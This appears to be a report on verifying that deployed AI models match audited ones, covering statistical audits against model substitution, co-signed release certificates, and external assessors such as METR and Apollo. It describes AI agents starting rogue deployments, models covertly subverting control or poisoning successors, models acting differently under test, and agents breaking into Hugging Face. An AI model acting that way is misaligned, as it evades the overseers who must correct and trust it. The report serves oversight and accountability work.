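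Guo and colleagues propose about 3,000 audits a day, and would fail a provider when at least four responses in a day look suspicious. Under their cautious assumptions, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests has at least a 30% chance of failing on any given day. If the days are independent, its chance of getting through a month without failing is below 1 in 40,000. They use a statistical model to estimate that false alarms occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 responses, because they tested only thousands of responses, too few to measure such a low rate directly.

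The method adds little overhead for an honest provider. Recording the scores reduced the number of requests the service could handle by 0.3% to 1.0%. An audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as a normal one, but the auditor picks so few that this hardly affects the total time. The prototype made its proofs inside TDX, Intel's trusted execution environment, although the abstract describes the method as needing no trusted hardware. A provider could use zero-knowledge proofs instead, but according to the paper these add substantially more overhead.

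IMMACULATE suits customers who worry about paying for one model and getting another. Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't recognize the auditor. Somebody hiding a safety problem may not fit these assumptions. If the developer gave a modified M to one customer and substituted ten responses in a million, 300 perfect checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding any of them. The checks would also miss M's filter being switched off, because the filter is separate from the model and removing it doesn't change the scores.

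*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that requires no proof from the provider after launch. Many services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. Before launch, the auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of words for each model, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the chosen words in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for that model. In an invented example, genuine summaries of a certain length contain 90 of these words on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary of that length with only 60 is 3.75 standard deviations below average, so the auditor would suspect a substitute.

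The provider has to cooperate by installing the add-on. The result also applies only to the summary, so a provider could have the real model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. And the scheme defines a model by its family and size, so it isn't meant to distinguish checkpoint 40 from checkpoint 41.

### How ready are these tools?

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to put such mechanisms in place to check each other's AI projects:

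| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report their own test results | High | Under 1 year |
| A TEE checks that the tested and deployed models match | Medium | 1–4 years |
| AI chips or packaging that show signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| AI chips that stop working if somebody tampers with them | Medium | 1–5 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The timelines assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. They also note that the easiest mechanism, self-reporting, provides very little assurance on its own.

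In November 2024, some researchers considered the check that a served model matches the tested one very close to production-ready, though they were unsure whether existing chips were secure enough. Since then, researchers have built prototypes of most of the pieces. Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated the whole sequence from test to response on a small model, and Guo and colleagues audited models of up to 70 billion parameters. But in August 2026, none of the nine companies on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard gave outsiders a way to match a response to a test.

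The security doubts may matter less to the hospital than to a government. Scher and Thiergart had in mind a country that would spend heavily to defeat the checks. A developer that wanted to cheat would have a smaller budget, and its employees might report it. TEEs that aren't secure enough for a treaty could still be useful to a domestic regulator.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest sending inspectors where the technology isn't ready. An inspector could watch M's engineers compute the digest of the weights on a live server and compare it with the digest in the assessor's report. The inspector would have to check that the engineers were running the real hashing program, and the result would apply only to that server on that day.

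## What does an external assessor's signature add?

M's developer can always sign a new version of its own documents. After the attack on the hospital, it could issue a second release certificate that leaves out the failed test, and date it 27 March. Witnesses could show that the new certificate entered the log late, but they never read the entries and know nothing about M. A co-signing rule adds a named assessor who reads the certificate and knows about M. The certificate is valid only if the developer and the assessor have both signed the same document.

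For M, the rule might work as follows:

1. Before testing starts, the developer logs a policy that names the assessor and gives the assessor's public key.
2. The developer drafts the certificate, including the digests of the tested checkpoint and the released system.
3. The assessor compares the draft with its own records. For instance, it checks that the digest listed for checkpoint 40 is the one it computed in March.
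4. Both parties sign the final text, which sets out the claims that each of them is responsible for.
5. The developer's servers load M's weights only if both signatures are valid. Customers such as the hospital can check the signatures too.

The developer can't certify M alone, because a certificate with one signature fails the check. It also can't rewrite the certificate in September unless the assessor signs the new text. To create a false record, the developer must now corrupt or deceive the assessor.

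A developer can bypass this check on servers it controls, just as it can bypass the rule requiring log receipts, so customers or regulators have to insist on seeing the certificate. The assessor must also keep its private key secret from the developer, or the developer can supply both signatures.

Requiring two signatures could be dangerous in an emergency. If engineers discover at 2 a.m. that a filter has failed, they shouldn't have to wait for the assessor to sign before taking M offline. The policy could let the developer restrict the service with only its own signature but require both signatures to expand it.

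A policy that accepts a signature from any of several assessors lets the developer shop around for approval. Suppose each of five assessors has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Naming M's assessor in the log before testing would also help, because outsiders could see if the developer later switched to another.

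### Three statements about M

A certificate with two signatures looks impressive, but the assessor may have vouched for very little. In M's case, it could sign any of these statements (the details are invented):

- Receipt: "On 12 March we received the developer's report on its cyber tests, with digest 7c1e. We have not checked its contents."
- Tests: "Between 2 and 16 March we ran 200 attack tasks on checkpoint 40, with manifest digest 9f3a. We used no filters or system prompt and allowed ten attempts per task. M solved 4% of the tasks. We did not test the lower-precision weights or the service."
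- Agreement: "We have read all the test results, including the failed repeat test, and examined the filters. We agree that releasing M as a hosted service, as this certificate describes it, poses an acceptable risk until 27 September."

An assessor can sign the receipt without access to M. The receipt is still useful because it fixes what the developer had told the assessor by 12 March. If the report left out two failed tests, the developer can't later claim that it disclosed them. But a customer who sees the assessor's name on the certificate could easily mistake the receipt for an endorsement.

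To sign the statement about tests, the assessor needs the checkpoint and enough computing power to run it. *Scheming research*, a list of assessments by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, describes the version of an OpenAI model that Apollo tested as a "near-final checkpoint, representative of GPT-5.3-Codex". The wording matters because it shows that this wasn't quite the released model and that somebody had to judge whether it was representative.

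To sign the agreement, the assessor needs to understand the whole service and have a standard for acceptable risk. Some assessors may refuse to sign on principle, since the public might reasonably want a government to set that standard. They could instead sign a statement of how large the risk is and leave the developer or a regulator to decide whether to accept it.

Developers have mostly asked outsiders for evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence for claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. An assessor can do this without taking responsibility for the release decision.

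Software that checks only whether the assessor's signature is valid would treat all three statements alike, so M's release policy has to specify which kind of statement it requires, as well as who must sign it.

### How much the assessor has seen

The four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues define, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), give readers a way to judge how much an assessor's conclusion is worth:

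| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Protection against deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Weak |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | Better, but the auditor still takes some claims on trust |
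| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer untested assumptions | Risks across the full range of relevant systems and processes | Stronger, but the auditor can't rule out material deception |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the assumptions that remain | The same range, with the most confidence | The auditor can rule out material deception |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Depending on the level and purpose of the audit, auditors may need to interview staff and see the model's internals, its training process, the company's allocation of computing power and its governance records.

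Some of this material is very sensitive. A company could show it to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company can't share directly, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

M's assessor had access to one checkpoint for two weeks, which is AAL-1 at best. That is enough to sign the statement about tests. Before signing the agreement, the assessor would want to examine the filters and the lower-precision weights, and to look for the two unlogged cyber tests in the developer's computing records.

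Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an assessor who sees only the final version of a model may miss the most serious risks. It gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor while still in internal use. The danger may also lie in the company's procedures, such as a monitoring system that doesn't cover every use of the model, which an assessor can't discover by testing the weights.

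### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews are the closest existing practice to an assessor's signed opinion, though METR used to describe its role modestly. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had piloted informal pre-deployment evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies but did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments about access.

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. A reviewer with both drafts can judge whether the redactions hide anything important and tell readers who see only the public version.

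In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR also used non-public material, some of it from an earlier review, and described its process in an appendix.

METR criticised the evidence, much of which came from a survey about how people used the model. It thought the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and that the question wording might have influenced the answers. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the wider argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

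METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR agreed because it had since run its own evaluations and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. If it had relied only on Anthropic's report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

A certificate with a single "assessor agrees" box would not have recorded this distinction. For M, the assessor should be able to answer separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the developer's evidence supports it. If the conclusion is right but the evidence doesn't support it, the developer was lucky and shouldn't use the same argument for its next model.

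METR published two versions of the review. The original, which METR recommends reading, covers the report as METR first received it. The updated version covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR promised a further update if the actual changes affected its opinion.

Publishing both versions lets readers see what the company changed after criticism, but it also makes a phrase such as "METR's review of the Risk Report" ambiguous. A release certificate would need to cite the digest of a particular version of the review, and the review would need to cite the digest of the draft it covers.

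### A report on four companies

METR next tried assessing companies rather than particular models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them.

METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against the company's efforts to stop it. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than before each release, so it wasn't deciding whether any model should go on sale.

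The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and made small edits for accuracy or to add information. But METR acknowledges several limits on its independence:

- Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned this only when it thought the redactions mattered a lot to its conclusions about risk.
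- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- METR relies on good relationships with the companies, and this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for describing these compromises openly. But a company's right to withdraw silently is a serious weakness, because if companies withdraw when the findings look bad, the public sees only the reviews they were willing to complete.

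A log could help here. M's developer entered the terms of the assessor's access at the start, as entry B. If the developer had then ended the assessment in the second week, outsiders who could see the log would know that it had begun and would ask why there was no report.

### Moving into the companies' offices

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months. That month, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner and said Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands.

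According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. If METR ever co-signs a release, it should keep its signing key off Anthropic's hardware.

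Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic sometimes shares details of a model's architecture after an internal review. The article raises a concern about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for external evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says its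 partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Thezvi describe what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.
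- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and expects to test the company's monitoring systems as well.
- Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

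Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. A company can benefit greatly from an outside specialist who helps fix its models, but customers should be wary if that specialist then signs a statement that the models are safe.

### Claims, conversations and formal attestations

Apollo's assessment of OpenAI comes closest to something an assessor could sign line by line. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies this approach at OpenAI, with a team of six working there for four months. They will assess four claims:

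1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to disprove than to prove. One clear attempt at subversion would refute the third claim. But random checks have the same limit here as in the search for substituted models. If Apollo found no attempts in 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts, as many as one in 1,000 of all transcripts could plausibly still contain one. In ten million transcripts, that would be 10,000 containing an attempt. Apollo could honestly sign a statement about what it searched and found, but not one saying that no model had ever attempted subversion.

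Working from stated claims also lets whoever chooses the claims decide what the assessor checks. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of only checking methods that the company has selected. M's assessor could truthfully confirm every claim on the developer's list even if the list didn't address the most worrying question.

Under the terms of Apollo's pilot, which Thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

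Suppose a similar rule applied to M, and an engineer told the assessor that somebody had switched off the monitoring system for a week in February. The assessor couldn't simply publish this, but it could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask the developer to attest to the outage. If the developer refused and the records were missing, the assessor could report the refusal but not the outage.

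Such a rule makes sense because the engineer might be mistaken, and a formal attestation makes the company responsible for the claim. If the attestation proved false, a court would have a signed statement from the company instead of somebody's notes from a conversation. The drawback is that the company can keep a true but awkward fact out of the report if nobody can confirm it elsewhere.

### What the evaluators asked for

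On 18 September, before the terms of most of these arrangements were public, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for access like that of highly privileged employees, control over findings, protection from retaliation, and evaluators with a range of views and expertise. The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI meet these conditions to different extents:

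| Condition in the letter | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Roughly equal to the company's risk assessment teams, with named exceptions | Only for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Candid one-on-one talks with relevant staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only with staff whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names |
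| Control over findings | No company veto | Independent conclusions, with the rule on staff conversations |
| Narrow redactions | Fixed categories, which METR can publicly challenge | Confidential information, which can include the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can explain the effect on its report. |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information because of security risks, technical difficulties or the need to protect intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. That promise is sensible, but Apollo may find it hard to verify because it can't see what OpenAI withholds.

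Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

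This could matter a great deal, because the engineer who knows about M's two missing tests might not be on the developer's list, and might not come forward if the developer has to be told first.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, wasn't persuaded and accused the company of quietly walking back its promise. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators.

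Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December, Nightingale researchers were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

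### Who edits the report?

In October, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. The talks also covered having company staff observe the evaluators at work, which could make other employees much less willing to speak freely.

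Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it would comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, it said.

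After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. An assessor who signed after the second day would have vouched for an analysis of incomplete records.

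OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but that their judgment calls had been affected by a concern about deterring companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. A co-signature would not remove this pressure and might increase it, because refusing to sign is more confrontational than softening a paragraph.

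Heavy redaction can also make an assessor's conclusion hard to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes a report from November in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about the estimate.

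Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would help competitors and might lead others to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

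McCandlish's argument is reasonable, and it explains why outsiders may need someone they trust to read what they can't. If METR logged a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted report before Anthropic made any cuts, a regulator who later saw the full text could judge whether the redactions were fair.

### Who pays?

An assessor that depends on a developer for money has a reason to sign. According to Clubic, Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

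The evaluators' letter calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025.

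Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting. It has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR already relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free tokens for using them.

Donations don't make METR fully independent, because it still needs companies to give it access, and they can choose a different evaluator next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

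Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For M, several developers could pay into a common fund and have somebody else choose the assessor. In their letter, the evaluators ask for funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering, which a common fund could provide.

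### No co-signed release so far

The published accounts of these reviews and embedded assessments don't mention an assessor cryptographically co-signing a frontier release or having the power to block one. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but the published terms give METR no power to block Anthropic's releases. The companies have committed to assessments, including in the White House accord they signed in September, but not to making releases depend on an assessor's permission.

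METR's review of the February Risk Report came out in May, about three months after Claude Opus 4.6, so it couldn't have been a condition of that release, though it could influence how Anthropic assessed later models. Unlike a co-signed certificate, the review covers one section of a risk report, and readers have no signed statement tying its conclusion to a particular set of weights.

Apollo's list of assessments has an entry for a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, dated 5 February, the day Anthropic released the model. According to the entry, Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". Anthropic released the model without one, though Apollo's decision doesn't mean it thought the model was dangerous. A binding co-signing rule that named Apollo would have given it a veto. Anthropic would have had to delay the release until Apollo was willing to sign, or publicly change the rule.

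## What if the assessor was shown an unrepresentative system?

Suppose the assessor co-signs M's certificate, and a court's expert examines it in September. Both signatures are valid. The digests match the files in the developer's archive, and the log proofs lead to a tree head that witnesses signed in March. According to the certificate, M solved 4% of the assessor's attack tasks. The expert then runs the same tasks on the live service, and M solves 15%.

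A developer can show the assessor an unrepresentative system without anybody forging a signature or altering an entry. The cryptographic checks compare files with files and documents with documents. They don't cover the two weeks when the assessor sent requests to a system the developer had set up for the assessment.

### Another checkpoint

The assessor computed the digest of checkpoint 40 from a folder the developer shared. But it ran its tests through an interface to one of the developer's servers, which had loaded checkpoint 38. The certificate gives the correct digest for the folder, and the assessor believes it tested those files.

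A developer could easily show the assessor an unrepresentative system by mistake. For example, an engineer might set up the test server with checkpoint 38 before the training team finishes checkpoint 40. If nobody restarts the server, the assessor tests the older checkpoint. From outside, this looks the same as the developer choosing checkpoint 38 because it was worse at hacking.

The best-known public case of a mismatched model is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025 for anyone to download. A different variant, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed the ranking reflected the public release.

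Meta had disclosed the difference in fine print. AI researchers found its acknowledgement that it had given LMArena an "experimental chat version", according to an article by Kylie Robison excerpted in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. According to AI News, a spokesperson said that Meta often explores several variants of a model, and Meta described this one as optimized for conversation. Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied manipulating benchmark scores.

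LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In them, the variant gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena changed its policies and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

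Meta submitted the variant deliberately, though it may have honestly misread the rules. A signed certificate would not have helped much by itself. LMArena could truthfully have signed a statement giving the variant's digest and rank, and readers would have made the same mistake. They also needed the released model's digest and a plain statement that the two differed.

### The same checkpoint in different surroundings

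Suppose the assessor did test checkpoint 40, together with the filter the committee required. During the tests, the filter blocked any request it rated at least 30% likely to be about attack code. Customers complained in the first week that it was blocking ordinary programming questions, so an engineer raised the threshold to 80%. The threshold is in a settings file that the certificate doesn't list, so every digest still matches.

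This is probably the easiest of the four kinds of misrepresentation to commit innocently, because the engineers who tune a live service are often not the ones who prepared it for testing, and they may never have heard of the certificate.

Changes like this can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Anthropic (2026) tested how often two of its models acknowledged other points of view when discussing politics. It tested them through its API with no added instructions, and on its claude.ai website with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness:

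| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |

The newer model did slightly worse than the older one through the API and considerably better on the website. Anthropic published both results. A certificate that listed only the website's figures would be accurate but would mislead a company that builds on the API.

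The same applies to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, and performed about the same with them. Anthropic has also released a single model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The system card for that release describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. A customer couldn't tell from a digest of the weights alone which safeguards applied.

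### Missing runs

The developer could also show the assessor the right system but only some of the results. Suppose M solves 6% of attack tasks of this kind on average, over the committee's limit of 5%. In a test of 200 tasks, M would still score 5% or less about 34% of the time by chance. If the developer runs the test five times and shares only the lowest score, M has about an 88% chance of appearing to meet the limit, assuming the runs are independent.

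Hiding four bad runs is dishonest, but honest engineers can produce a similar bias. When M scores 8%, somebody checks whether the test went wrong, finds that a server timed out, and discards the run, but nobody checks when M scores 4%. Although each decision seems reasonable, the team discards faulty runs only when the results are bad.

Willison notes that the Maverick episode drew attention to LMArena's policy of letting developers test models anonymously. A few weeks after Llama 4 came out, a group of researchers said they had counted as many as 27 Meta models in private testing in a single month before the release. LMArena called their account misleading and said it published a score only for the model that a developer released. That rule stops a developer from advertising a score that belongs to a different model. But a developer that tests 27 variants and releases the top scorer will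 still, on average, get an inflated score, because luck helped put that variant on top.

### Statements the assessor couldn't check

The assessor had neither the time nor the access to test everything about M. Suppose the developer told it that the filter blocks 99% of requests for attack code, and the assessor repeated this in its report with the words "according to the developer". If the summary for the committee left those words out, the committee could read the figure as the assessor's own finding.

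The person who supplied the figure may have believed it. An engineer might have measured 99% on English requests, and a manager might have passed the number on without knowing that nobody had tested other languages. The certificate can therefore contain a false claim even though nobody lied, which makes intent hard to establish afterwards.

Readers can't rely on a common format to show which claims an assessor tested and which it was only told. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges that a lack of technical standards can lead assessors to structure their work inconsistently. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 28 earlier works to propose a reporting template. An assessor would have to state who it is, what it covered, its methods, the resources it had, how it protected the integrity of the process, who reviewed the work,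 and its assumptions and limitations. The 99% figure for M would then have appeared under assumptions, and the committee could have asked for a test.

Before publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment section to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, along with relevant discussions from the company's internal Slack. It asked the model to identify any material misrepresentations or missing concerns and printed the reply, which described the section as "a fair summary". This is more than most companies offer, but Anthropic built the reviewer and controlled what it could read, so an outsider still has to rely on Anthropic.

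### When a mismatch is the cautious choice

The Opus 4.7 card also contains a mismatch, which Anthropic disclosed and Abraham and Bucknall noted. Some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal checkpoints, including versions without safeguards.

Reporting the highest score is cautious if the question is whether a model is too dangerous to release. If M's developer tests checkpoints 36 to 40 against a limit of 5% and none scores above 4.8%, checkpoint 40 has passed too. Removing safeguards before testing is cautious for a similar reason. A model that refuses every attack task scores zero, however skilled it is, and somebody may later find a way around the refusals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for instance, reports tests of influence operations on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. That version remained well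 below the capability needed to run an operation autonomously, and the fully trained model refused.

This caution produces some false alarms. If five checkpoints would each solve 4% of tasks in the long run, their highest score on a 200-task test will average about 5.6% by chance. M would then appear to break the limit when it doesn't.

When a high score is good, as with the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, the highest figure is the most flattering, so a cautious developer would report the lowest. Readers also cannot use a maximum to judge whether the filters work, because it may come from a version without filters.

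A certificate can include such figures if it describes them exactly. M's entry might read: "Highest score in any cyber test of checkpoints 36 to 40: 4.8%, by checkpoint 38 with refusals removed. Score of the released system: 3.1%." The entry should also list the digest of every version tested. If nobody tested the released system separately, the entry should say "not measured" in place of the second figure, because readers will otherwise assume that the first figure describes the released system.

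### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Car regulators have faced this problem. A new car model needs a certificate of conformity from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can be sold in the United States. The EPA issued authentic certificates for Volkswagen's diesel cars from the 2009 model year onwards. But software in the cars recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. In September 2015 the EPA said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

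Matching the tested cars to those on sale would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, because both contained it. A car taken straight from a showroom would still have passed in the laboratory. The regulators also relied on a statement from Volkswagen that they hadn't checked. Manufacturers had to describe any device that altered the emission controls, but Volkswagen left this one out of its applications.

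The evidence came from tests that the cars did not detect. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the diesel models on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Their report, published in May 2014, showed far higher emissions than in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December, but when Californian regulators tested the repaired cars, emissions were still too high. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges, which rules out honest error. The threat to withhold the next certificate seems to have been more effective than a year of technical discussion about the old ones.

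An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody designed it to. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) warns that this increasingly affects evaluations for behaviours such as deception.

### Letting the assessor choose what it tests

M's assessor could take the weights from the production store that the customer-facing servers load from, instead of accepting a server the developer has prepared. It would compute the digest itself and copy the system prompt, filters and settings at the same time. This would have exposed the mix-up with checkpoint 38 on the first day.

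The assessor should also choose which servers to inspect, and when. If one server in ten ran a different version, a random sample of 29 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The main drawback of testing the production copy is delay. M's lower-precision weights may not exist until a few days before launch, so two weeks of tests on them would delay the release by nearly that long. A faster plan is to test checkpoint 40 early, as the assessor did, then repeat some of the tests on the production copy to see whether the results hold.

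The developer also has to give outsiders some access to its most valuable files. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that companies won't grant access to a model's internal computations because doing so could expose trade secrets. It proposes running the evaluation inside the kind of protected hardware that can also prove a model's identity. An interface would show the assessor the necessary signals without revealing the weights, and a controlled channel would limit what information leaves the hardware. This would reduce the risk of a leak, but the developer and the assessor would both have to trust another system.

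### Seeing every run

To deal with missing runs, the developer and the assessor could log a list of tests before any start, with the number of attempts, the pass mark and the permitted reasons for discarding a run. Every item would later need either a result or a recorded reason for its absence. Whoever decides that a run was faulty should do so without seeing the score. This takes almost no extra work and removes the bias that comes from looking for faults only in bad results.

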